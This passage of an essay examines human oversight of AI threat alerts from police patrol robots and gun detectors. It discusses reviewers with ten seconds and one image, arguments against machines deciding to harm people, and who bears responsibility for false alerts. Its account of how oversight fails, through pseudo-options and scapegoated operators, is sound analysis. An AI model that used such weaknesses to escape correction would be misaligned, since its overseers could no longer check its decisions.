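Vendors could bring their systems closer to the experiment by asking reviewers what they see before revealing the software's label. Green cites research in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of algorithms. Asking first would take a few more seconds, and reviewers would still know that the software had flagged something. But a reviewer who has already typed "phone" might find it easier to disagree with the software.

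### Ten seconds and one image

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, including what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to everyone's interests. All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

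Suppose a reviewer has ten seconds and one image of the man in the car park. A reviewer in the loop has causal power, but one on the loop loses it when the ten seconds run out. That power is weaker still if other people receive the alert at the same time. At Kenwood, for example, the cancellation did not stop the principal from calling for help. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those with such a choice.

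Epistemic access is the biggest problem. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a bag of crisps in a sharp picture, but a reviewer cannot identify a dark blur however long they look. The reviewer also cannot see what the man did before or after the picture, or find out that he is the night cleaner. However, Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge. A reviewer who cannot identify the object has to guess if the only buttons are "approve" and "reject", but may still know the right thing to do if a third button, "cannot tell", sends the robot round for another look.

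A reviewer can exercise self-control even under a short deadline; Sterz and colleagues count a split-second decision to hit a stop button as self-controlled. A long, repetitive shift is a greater threat to self-control. After dismissing 200 alerts caused by umbrellas and bag straps, a reviewer may be unable to give the next image full attention, even when trying. Shorter shifts and varied work should help more than an instruction to concentrate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of such jobs and recommends making the work motivating and satisfying.

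A well-meaning reviewer may still weigh the risks one-sidedly. Someone whose employer calls a missed gun the worst possible outcome will want to protect bystanders, and may give too little thought to what armed officers could do to the man. Paperwork can also bias reviewers toward approving alerts. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. A vendor could reduce this pressure by asking for a reason for both approvals and rejections, or only for approvals.

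This reviewer can therefore dismiss obvious mistakes, which could spare many people a visit from the police. But the reviewer lacks the evidence to confirm that a blurred object is a gun, so a police force that sends armed officers on the reviewer's word alone is relying mainly on the software.

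## Should a machine ever decide to harm a person?

Critics of armed robots argue that a machine should never decide to harm a person. This objection may also apply to a patrol robot that only sends alerts, even though people decide how to respond. If none of the people who handle an alert, including the officers sent to the scene, have the evidence to correct the software, its mistake may determine whom the officers point their guns at.

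The critics rely on three premises:

- Lawful force requires judgements of necessity and proportion that machines cannot make.
- People deserve a decision by someone who grasps what harming them means.
- Somebody must be able to answer for the harm.

Each premise counts against machine decisions even if the other two are false, so anyone defending autonomous armed robots has to answer all three. Most of the debate concerns weapons of war. Two people who extended it to policing were Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School.

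### Judging necessity and proportion

Soldiers may lawfully attack people for belonging to an enemy force, but police may not. In a 2014 United Nations report, Heyns argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the circumstances of each case, including the person's intentions, before using force. He doubted that autonomous weapons could understand human intentions well enough to choose the right level of force.

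Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains the international standards such a machine would have to meet. Police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could interpret tone of voice and facial expressions, take account of a suspect's mental state, or talk somebody out of violence. People might also behave differently in front of a machine, which might then mistake their fear for aggression.

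*Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (Asaro, 2016) examined the ethics of robots that use force against people. A draft from the same year, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), explains why recognising a gun is only a small part of recognising a threat. Almost any object can be a weapon, a gun may be a toy, and in some places it is legal to carry a real one. A robot would have to judge whether a person intended to hurt somebody and was able to, and notice if the person surrendered. Asaro adds that a robot that predicts violence and responds with force may provoke the violence it predicted.

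These claims about what machines can do may stop being true, and a ban that rested only on them might then have to end. In 2016 Asaro thought it nearly impossible for current and foreseeable robots to understand a movement in its context. General-purpose AI models can now describe what people in a video are doing and give reasons. The patrol-robot software that Zhou and colleagues tested did this, though with many mistakes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law* accepts that autonomous weapons may be able to comply with the rules of armed conflict, but still argues that humans should make decisions involving complex and conflicting values.

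A robot also has no life to defend. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, grants that a soldier who cannot tell whether someone is a fighter might shoot out of fear, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Asaro argues that because a robot can suffer only damage, it has no legal right of self-defence and could use force only to protect people. Joh suggests in *Policing Police Robots* that robots might reduce injuries to suspects as well as danger to officers. In Taylor's simulator experiment, for example, a robot could have waited to see that the man had pulled out a phone.

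A robot has no life to defend, which is a good argument for keeping officers out of danger but a much weaker one for letting software decide, because the same is true of a remotely operated robot. As the international relations blog Duck of Minerva points out, removing the operator from the scene removes the pressure to shoot before being shot. Anyone who wants software to decide would have to show that it decides better than a calm operator watching the same video, or that some emergencies develop too quickly for any operator to respond.

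### What people deserve from whoever harms them

Heyns separates whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should. He thinks they should not, even if they become more accurate than people. Human Rights Watch agrees, arguing that respect for human dignity depends on the process behind the use of force and not just on its results. On this view, even a machine that always identified its targets correctly would wrong the people it shot, because it could not understand the value of a life.

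Heyns compares autonomous weapons with mandatory death sentences. In both cases, somebody decides in advance that anyone who meets certain criteria should die, without knowing the person or the circumstances. A human who may lawfully shoot can still choose not to, and Heyns fears autonomous weapons would remove this chance of mercy. His 2014 report raised a similar concern about weapons that are not designed to kill. He thought people could easily see the use of unmanned systems against striking mine workers as "less than human treatment".

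Pope Leo XIV takes a similar position in his May 2026 encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. He wrote that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not understand what they produce, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his demand that lethal decisions remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

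The appeal to dignity is problematic because the idea is vague and many other things also violate dignity. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in this respect and advises their critics not to rely on dignity alone. An officer who fires within half a second hardly considers the value of a life either. A person facing a tired or prejudiced officer might well prefer a machine that waits.

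Heyns answers that some humans lack a sense of the value of life, but machines can never have one. This does little to help somebody facing one of those humans. Asaro's better reply is that the machine might be no fairer. Robots deployed using data from past police work would probably go mainly to poor and minority neighbourhoods, where they would make more arrests and so generate data that seemed to justify sending more robots. Asaro would worry even about a robot that followed the rules perfectly, because many US rules permit force that international standards forbid.

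But if the question is what people deserve, those whom the police are most likely to harm should have a large say in the answer. Asaro wants communities to help set the standards for police use of force, and some might choose the machine. Suppose there were strong evidence that officers would wrongly kill 50 people in situations where machines would wrongly kill ten. Heyns's position would still leave the decision to officers, and 40 more people would die. The chance of mercy is valuable, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh those deaths. The appeal to dignity is more convincing in a long standoff, when there is time for mercy, than when an officer would be acting on reflex.

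### Who could answer for the harm

Heyns warned that "decreased personal involvement" by officers raises the question of who is responsible when things go wrong (Common Dreams, 2014). Human Rights Watch sees obstacles to convicting an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, and to holding programmers liable in civil law. Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems legal personhood could leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

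Legislators could decide in advance who is liable when a police robot harms someone. *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) recommends strict civil liability when an autonomous police robot uses lethal force by mistake, so that victims' families could win compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Leaving decisions to humans does not guarantee accountability either. Asaro observes that US police officers have often escaped charges or conviction even when their actions were recorded on video. A robot's log might be better evidence of what happened than an officer's memory.

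Strict liability would determine who pays for the death, but not who has to explain it or who deserves blame. A police chief who sent the robot on patrol could still be made to explain that choice, and would deserve blame if the chief knew of the robot's faults. The need for accountability therefore more clearly supports requiring a named person to accept responsibility before an armed robot goes out than banning such robots permanently. Some blame might still belong to nobody, a possibility philosophers call the responsibility gap.

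### Should armed robots first prove several times safer?

One compromise would be to allow autonomous armed robots only after they had proved several times safer than officers. Heyns comes close to this idea in his work on war, where he thinks autonomous weapons should have to do better than the average soldier, partly because the people who judge soldiers' mistakes are often other soldiers and tend to be lenient. Asaro regards current police performance as a terrifyingly low standard for a robot. A large margin would also allow for mistakes the tests had missed, which matters because every robot running the same software might repeat them.

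Proving such a margin on the street would be very difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that officers wrongly shoot somebody in one of every 10,000 encounters with a person reported to be armed. A robot five times safer would make this mistake at most once in 50,000 encounters. Even if the robot made no mistakes, it would need about 150,000 encounters before statisticians could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate was that low. With fewer encounters, a robot that was not five times safer could have more than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. New York's police had used their robot dog only five times by 2024.

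Testing in a simulator takes far fewer trials, because designers can fill the simulator with situations that people find difficult. In Taylor's experiment, 28 per cent of officers who heard nothing about an object shot the man with the phone. A robot would be five times safer in that situation if it shot him less than 5.6 per cent of the time, and about 52 trials without a mistake would show this with 95 per cent confidence. The trials would have to vary, since passing the same scene 52 times would prove little about how the robot would act in other scenes.

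Evaluators would need to count the people a robot failed to protect as well as those it wrongly shot, because a robot that never fired would have a perfect score if only wrongful shootings counted. They should compare the robot with officers operating the same robot remotely as well as with officers on the scene. Otherwise, they could credit the software's decisions for a benefit that came from keeping officers out of danger. They would also have to report results separately for groups such as disabled people, whose behaviour the software might misread.

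Police could collect some evidence from real incidents without giving the robot any power to act. A person would make the decisions while the software recorded what it would have done, and independent experts would later compare the two sets of decisions without knowing which was which. Heyns suggests imagining a similar comparison for military targeting. But this method cannot show how people would have reacted to an armed robot, and a major software update could make the old results unreliable.

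If a robot passed all these tests, that would resolve the doubts about necessity and proportion, at least for the situations tested, but Heyns's objection about dignity would remain.

### Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five Dallas police officers and wounded nine other people. Sinclair recounts that Johnson barricaded himself in a parking garage, and that police sent in a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of plastic explosive, which they detonated, killing him. The case became central to the debate about armed police robots, although people identified Johnson, chose the explosive and set it off, so no machine decided to kill him.

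A legal commentary published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, compares giving the command in Dallas to a sniper pulling a trigger. On this view, the accountability problems of autonomous weapons did not arise because a human was always in control. The ACLU said that killing by remote-controlled robot might be appropriate in extraordinary situations that justify lethal force, but warned that using robots for force raises significant questions.

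Dallas raises the different question of why police should kill when the robot's operator is safe. Duck of Minerva finds it troubling that police might choose lethal force when a robot could deliver something like tear gas instead. Heyns objected in 2014 that unmanned systems generally do not allow police to capture people. But the Hyannis arrest, in which police used a robot dog and tear gas, showed that a robot can sometimes make capture easier. It is uncertain whether gas would have worked in Dallas.

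San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted in November 2022 to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme circumstances. It reversed the decision about a week later, after protests. Under the policy, senior officers would have decided when to use the robots this way, so the dispute was over whether police should have this weapon at all and did not concern letting a machine decide to kill.

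Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, came closer to combining an armed robot with threat alerts. It announced a remotely operated Taser drone, with the aim of incapacitating a mass shooter in less than 60 seconds. The plan also included a camera network that, according to a partner company, could help people and AI identify a threat before anyone fired. A human would still have operated the drone, but if software had picked out the supposed gunman, the operator might have had only seconds to notice a mistake. Axon paused the project in June 2022, when most members of its ethics board resigned over it.

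Axon has since expanded its camera drone business. In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion investment in drone maker Skydio that will make Axon the only seller of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. In another announcement that month, about police in Howard County, Maryland, Axon promised AI tools "with decision-making always remaining in human hands". That promise does not specify what the people making the decisions will know or how long they will have to make them.

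Sinclair argues that the more autonomous a police robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be. He would let a remotely operated robot use deadly force when patrolling with a human partner, but would not give an autonomous one weapons designed only to kill. The Policing Project instead calls for a moratorium on all robot force, including less-lethal force, because oversight of police is weak and nobody knows enough about how such robots affect people. Neither reason depends on a machine making the decision, so both would apply to the robot used in Dallas as much as to an autonomous one.

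### Does the argument cover recommendations?

A threat alert cannot injure anyone by itself, and the main critics of autonomous weapons do not treat recommendations as machine decisions. Human Rights Watch excludes software that helps soldiers choose targets from its definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human still has to act. But it finds that such software shares some faults with autonomous weapons, including biased data and conclusions that nobody can explain. Heyns thinks judges can and should use computers to inform their decisions, provided the judges make the value judgements themselves.

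Leo XIV's October speech bears more directly on police alerts. In the English version quoted by Catholic Culture, he warns that placing a person on a "target list" risks reducing them to a data point. The official Italian text (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*) refers to a list of suspects, which is much closer to what police software produces. He also says that decisions about freedom, as well as life and force, must remain under "effective, informed and responsible" human oversight.

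Including freedom widens what counts as harm. Being handcuffed or held at gunpoint is a harm, and the Kenwood students suffered both without anyone firing a shot. If only physical injury counted, a threat alert would almost never determine whether somebody came to harm, since an officer would still have to decide whether to shoot. Asaro suggests that pointing a weapon and shouting a warning should come before force, which is sensible if the person is dangerous. For someone holding a phone, it is terrifying and could turn deadly if he moves his hand. Asaro recognises that wrongly taking away someone's freedom can have irrevocable consequences.

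Officers who respond to a report of a gun may draw their weapons before they have seen the person clearly. Their decision to aim at the person then depends mostly on the report. One can judge whether the officers or the software really made that decision by asking whether the officers would have acted without the software's alert, whether they had independent information, and whether they had time to doubt the alert.

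#### Would the officer have acted without the alert?

If officers would have detained the man anyway, perhaps because a passer-by had reported him, the alert made little difference. Otherwise, the alert was a cause of his detention, but this alone does not show that the software made the decision. Any useful alert changes what somebody does. A smoke alarm, for example, causes people to leave a building, but they can still check for a fire.

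Officers may also misjudge how much an alert influenced them. In Taylor's experiment, a false report of a gun raised the share of officers who shot from 28 to 62 per cent, although none of them gave it as a reason. Because Taylor assigned the reports at random, these figures imply that at least 55 per cent of the shootings after the false report would not have happened without it (34 ÷ 62). A police force would learn more by comparing how officers respond to similar calls with and without alerts than by asking them afterwards.

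#### Did the officer have independent information?

Information is independent if it could have shown that the software was wrong. A screenshot of the flagged image is not independent, and neither is the approval of a reviewer who saw only that image. At Kenwood, several people had relayed the claim by the time the police arrived, but all of them relied on one camera.

A caller told police in Redmond, Washington, that three teenagers in balaclavas were waving what looked like rifles. According to Spider's Web's *Policjant jeszcze jedzie, a dron już patrzy. To przyszłość interwencji* (2026), a drone reached the teenagers before officers did, and its operators saw that the guns were airsoft replicas. The officers learned this on the way. A person made the original mistake, but the same kind of separate check could have corrected a false alert from a robot.

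What officers see for themselves on arrival is also evidence, but Taylor's results suggest that the alert will influence how they interpret it.

#### Was there time to doubt it?

Time to doubt an alert helps only if it goes to someone who has evidence and the power to stop the response. At Kenwood, the organisations involved had plenty of time. The three officials cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first of the armed officers arrived, but that officer had only about two minutes between dispatch and arrival, according to the lawsuit's timing.

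Drones can provide some of the missing time. Spider's Web reports that Redmond's drones arrive in 93 seconds on average and reach the scene before officers in more than 80 per cent of flights. The extra time is useful only if the operator is free to question the original report.

#### A robot that flags a gun

Suppose again that a patrol robot mistakes a man's phone for a gun, and that no passer-by has called the police. Officers could go in immediately, or wait at a distance while an operator moves the robot for a better view and speaks to the man through its loudspeaker.

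| | Officers go in on the alert alone | Officers wait for a second look |
|---|---|---|
| Would they have acted without the alert? | No | No |
| Do they have independent information? | No; the reviewer and dispatcher relied on the same picture | Yes; they have a view from another side and can see how he responds |
| Do they have time to doubt the alert? | Seconds, with guns drawn | A minute or more, from a safe distance |
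| Who in effect decides whether to aim at him? | Mostly the software | Mostly the officers |

If officers go in immediately, the argument against machine decisions applies to the alert almost as strongly as it would to an armed robot. Nobody has judged whether aiming a gun at this man is necessary, or considered him as a person rather than a shape in a picture. The officers can explain why they trusted the message, but not why the software classified the phone as a gun. The argument does not apply in the same way to the final decision to shoot, because an officer who sees the phone can still hold fire.

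If the officers wait, the alert works more like a tip. Police often act on tips from people, who also make mistakes, so it would be unreasonable to demand certainty from software. But a dispatcher can ask a caller what the man is doing, how far away he is and whether he has threatened anybody. A vendor that wants police to treat its alerts like tips should give dispatchers a way to find out the same things, for example by connecting them to the robot's live video and its operator.

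Officers should make the decision themselves even when an alert is correct. A man with a gun could be a plain-clothes police officer or carrying it lawfully, so the officers still have to judge whether he is a threat.

An alert alone can justify sending officers, keeping bystanders away and getting a closer look, since these do little harm if the software is wrong. Pointing guns at the person it flags or handcuffing him should require further evidence, such as a clear view of the weapon, a call reporting the same threat or the sound of shots. If people are already running from gunfire, officers have that evidence and should not wait for a robot to check. The rule is dangerous when a gunman has not yet fired, because he might start shooting while officers take a second look.

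## Can a machine's recommendation leave nobody responsible?

When a wrong alert leads to an injury, there may be nobody to blame, but someone will almost always be responsible in at least one of the five senses distinguished earlier. In police work, the greater danger is probably that people who had very little control, such as the reviewer, will be blamed instead of those who had much more, such as the vendor and the police chief.

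### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Put together, their argument runs:

- People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
- Nobody controls or can foresee each particular output of a machine that learns.
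- The machine cannot deserve blame either.
- So when such an output causes harm, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias uses ordinary objects to explain the role of control in responsibility. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing what the machine will do.

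Machines that keep learning in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that blaming the programmers for a choice they could not predict would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander did not control the choice either, and nobody can really punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because respect for enemies requires that somebody can take responsibility for killing them.

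The argument is much weaker for threat alerts, because a vendor can foresee a good deal about a gun detector. If the vendor trains the software and leaves it unchanged until the next update, engineers can test it on thousands of pictures and estimate how often it will mistake phones for guns, even though they can't know whose phone it will mistake. A drunk driver also doesn't know whom he will hit, but people rightly blame him for taking the risk.

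Both philosophers allow for this reply. Matthias says in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. It is the main point for threat alerts, because everyone in the business knows that some alerts will be false. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. Similarly, a police chief who sends out a gun-detecting robot accepts that it will sometimes flag a phone as a gun.

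### When the machine only advises

Requiring a person to approve each alert seems to close the gap, since that person can take responsibility for the result. Matthias rejects this solution for one of his own examples, software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that nobody would need the software if an expert were available to check every diagnosis.

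Police alerts are different because reviewers and officers are available, but a milder version of his objection still applies. Police use detection software partly because they cannot pay people to watch all the video, so they are unlikely to pay people to investigate every alert at length.

Sparrow thinks requiring human approval avoids the problem for a while, although he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up. He also argues that a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose display shows other aircraft as icons that software has labelled friendly or hostile. The pilot decides whether to fire, but may know nothing about the target except what the software shows. If the label is wrong, the pilot controlled the decision without knowing what the target was.

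Some people who handle a threat alert are more like this pilot than others. The reviewer sees a picture, so can at least disagree with the label. A dispatcher who receives only the words "man with a gun" is in almost the same position as the pilot. The officer starts in that position too, but then sees the man. The dispatcher therefore has the best excuse for believing a false alert, even though the decision to send armed officers may be the most important one before anybody reaches the car park.

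Ignorance is a good excuse only for someone who could not reasonably have learned more. A dispatcher who receives an alert about a gun can ask who saw it and whether anyone has looked from another angle. If the rules leave no time for these questions, or the vendor provides nobody to answer them, the dispatcher deserves less blame and the people who designed the procedure deserve more. The dispatcher's excuse therefore does not show that nobody is responsible.

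### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, and that organisations can lose all four without using a machine that learns. When many people each contribute a little to a decision, every one of them may have a fair excuse. Scholars call this the problem of many hands.

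Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with the culpability gap, in which harm occurs and nobody deserves blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that designers and operators who can always excuse themselves will have less reason to be careful, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation. Angry people may also look for a scapegoat.

A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their part in an event to one another. The officer can tell the injured man, "I was told you had a gun", but may be unable to say why anyone believed it. Even experts may not know. The vendor and the state inspector disagreed about what had set off the false alert at Kenwood High School.

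Public agencies also have a duty to explain their actions to bodies such as city councils, and when they cannot, there is a public accountability gap. Software can move discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. In the United States, some contractors have been unable or unwilling to explain mistakes in the software that states use to allocate welfare benefits. A police chief could likewise be unable to explain a robot's mistaken alert if the vendor treats its alert threshold and test results as trade secrets.

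The active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent it, or recognise that duty but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. An engineer might think the vendor has no responsibility for what police do with an alert. A reviewer might know that a blurred picture proves nothing but approve the alert for fear of missing a gun.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. An insurance fund could pay the injured man promptly without anyone explaining what happened or changing the system. Better explanations of the software would not be enough either, because an explanation that arrives months later does not help a reviewer who has ten seconds to decide.

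Blame also does not always require an explanation of the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable system can be culpable if it kills civilians. A police chief therefore could not escape blame by saying that nobody understands how the detector works. If the chief knew that beforehand, it was a reason to limit what officers could do in response to an alert.

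### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to address all four gaps through meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They adopt a version by Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven that sets two conditions for the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules.

Tracking requires the arrangement of people and software to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The software does not have to understand those reasons, because the people working with it can respond to them. One way to test an alert system is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the police response changes. For example, testers could check whether anyone tells the officers if a guard recognises the man as the night cleaner, and whether the reviewer can withdraw the alert if the man lifts the object to his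 ear.

Kenwood failed this test because the officials' cancellation did not change the police response. The officials reached the right answer, but the arrangement as a whole still did not respond to the most important fact.

Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system knows enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to meet that responsibility.

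In the car park, this knowledge and ability may belong to different people. The vendor's engineer knows how often the detector mistakes phones for guns but has no say in how police respond. The officer decides how to approach the man but has probably never seen the error rate. The reviewer may not know the error rate and may have no influence over the response after approving the alert. A police force could satisfy the tracing condition by appointing a commander who studies the error rates and can change the rules for responding or suspend the alerts.

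These conditions help find faults, but they leave open the difficult question of whose reasons should come first. The vendor wants to avoid missing a gun, the site owner wants to avoid trouble, and the man wants to make a phone call without being shot. A system could track the vendor's reasons extremely well and still be dangerous to the man. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to identify such conflicts, but someone still has to resolve them, and it should not be the vendor when the decision is whether to point a gun at somebody.

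Tracing could also become a formality. If it requires only one suitably informed person, an organisation might appoint a safety director and leave its reviewers as rushed and ignorant as before. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci clearly don't intend this, since they also want to prevent scapegoating. A police force should therefore check what each person in the chain knows and can do, as well as naming someone at the top.

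### When the wrong person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries more that blame will fall on the nearest human than that it will disappear. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems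 with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that looking only at them hides the choices of the designers, managers and regulators who put them in that position. Looking only at a reviewer who approves a blurred picture because the screen has no "cannot tell" button hides the same kinds of choices.

The Kenwood principal only partly fits this description. She had little control over how the district distributed alerts, but she decided to contact the school's police officer. Someone can be in a moral crumple zone and still deserve some blame.

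Green argues that rules requiring human oversight encourage this kind of blame-shifting, because a government can praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then answer criticism by pointing to the people who supervise it. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted a jobseeker-assessment algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations. If something goes wrong, agency leaders and vendors can blame whoever gave the final approval.

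Green finds the same pattern in Detroit's wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Representatives of all three companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the people who used it. The police chief told a television interviewer that the investigation had failed, not the technology. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible, because they chose to use a poorly tested system with known weaknesses on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

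According to Green, the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence against the decision to rely on it, but it does little to excuse the detective. An investigator who knows that a lead is usually wrong has more reason to look for other evidence before arresting someone. Green is right that leaders should not escape blame, but it would be a mistake to shift all of it to them.

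These cases show how easily an organisation can discuss one employee's error instead of its own decisions. They are individual cases, so they are not evidence of how often the public blames an operator unfairly.

Front-line staff have especially little control over systematic bias. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, distinguish the "retail bias" of one official from the "wholesale bias" of software. They imagine a caseworker who handles 12 cases a day and is unconsciously unfair to people with a certain kind of eyebrows. The caseworker would affect about 3,000 people a year. If 300 caseworkers had to use software with the same bias, it could affect 900,000 people a year, and people could not avoid it by asking for a different caseworker.

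A reviewer who sees one alert at a time may never notice that the software flags dark-skinned people's phones more often. Adensamer and Klausner argue that such employees cannot be held responsible for the discrimination, because people should never be responsible for more than they have the power to decide. They warn of a "responsibility vacuum" unless managers, programmers and the people who check the software's quality settle which of them is responsible.

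### Making leaders justify the system first

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable and giving evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

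For evidence, Green suggests experiments on how ordinary people, and then professionals, use the algorithm, followed by monitoring of the results after adoption. For approval, he points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. If a patrol robot's alerts later led to an injury, people could ask why the chief and the council had accepted the evidence, as well as why the reviewer had accepted the picture.

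Green would give an algorithm less influence when a decision requires more human discretion or when the algorithm is less trustworthy. Recognising a gun requires fairly little discretion, but deciding whether to point a weapon at the person holding it requires a great deal. Under his approach, a police force might reasonably use a well-tested detector to choose which video a person watches and leave the decision to confront somebody entirely to officers.

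Public approval will not always produce good decisions. Most voters might support a system that mainly endangers a minority living near the patrol route, and council members may understand the error rates no better than the chief did. The police could also use the vote as a new excuse, saying that the city approved the robot. Green's proposal would work better if the council had to hear from the people the robot was likely to flag, and could withdraw its permission when the results were poor.

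### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to restrict or ban autonomous systems and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap.

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* also rejects the idea of a responsibility gap, arguing that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean a duty to answer for what happened, which people can have without being at fault. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

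Kiener illustrates this with a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame. But if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the child's parents again. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an acknowledgement of his part, an account of the care he took and perhaps an apology. Other philosophers disagree, because the accident does not reflect any bad judgement by the driver.

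Kiener's view is persuasive for police work, where the state has deliberately given officers the power to injure people. It also makes it hard for a vendor to claim that its involvement ended when someone approved an alert. But a duty to answer does not replace blame. An injured man might receive several sincere explanations and still want to know whether anyone had been careless. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people creates practical difficulties.

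Another reply is that commanders should answer for the systems they choose to use. Sparrow objects that this is unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The objection hardly applies to a police chief whose robot issues alerts, since the chief can decide where it patrols, what officers do when it flags someone and whether to keep using it. But the chief can deserve blame only for problems a reasonable chief would have known about. If the vendor hid test results that showed a problem, the vendor deserves the blame for it.

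Some people would instead keep responsibility with the officer who uses force. Adensamer and Klausner see the appeal of this, even though they want to protect employees from blame for what software does. They point out that it is already very hard to discipline police officers who discriminate, so moving responsibility further from the individual is especially worrying. A police force could excuse every bad shooting by blaming the alert.

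Their principle about scope for decision-making suggests a sensible way to divide responsibility. An officer should not take the blame for how the software classified the phone, which was outside the officer's control. But the officer usually had some control over how close to stand, whether to take cover and when to fire, and must answer for those choices whatever the alert said.

Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but consider some tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept similar gaps for AI if its makers kept failures as rare as technically possible and minimised the risk to each person.

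Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers should not decide what counts as reasonable. Courts judging medical negligence have become less willing to rely on doctors' opinions alone, partly because professionals can favour their own interests. The same caution applies to a vendor that describes its false-alert rate as the industry standard. Residents who might find themselves at gunpoint have a better claim than the vendor to say how much risk they will accept.

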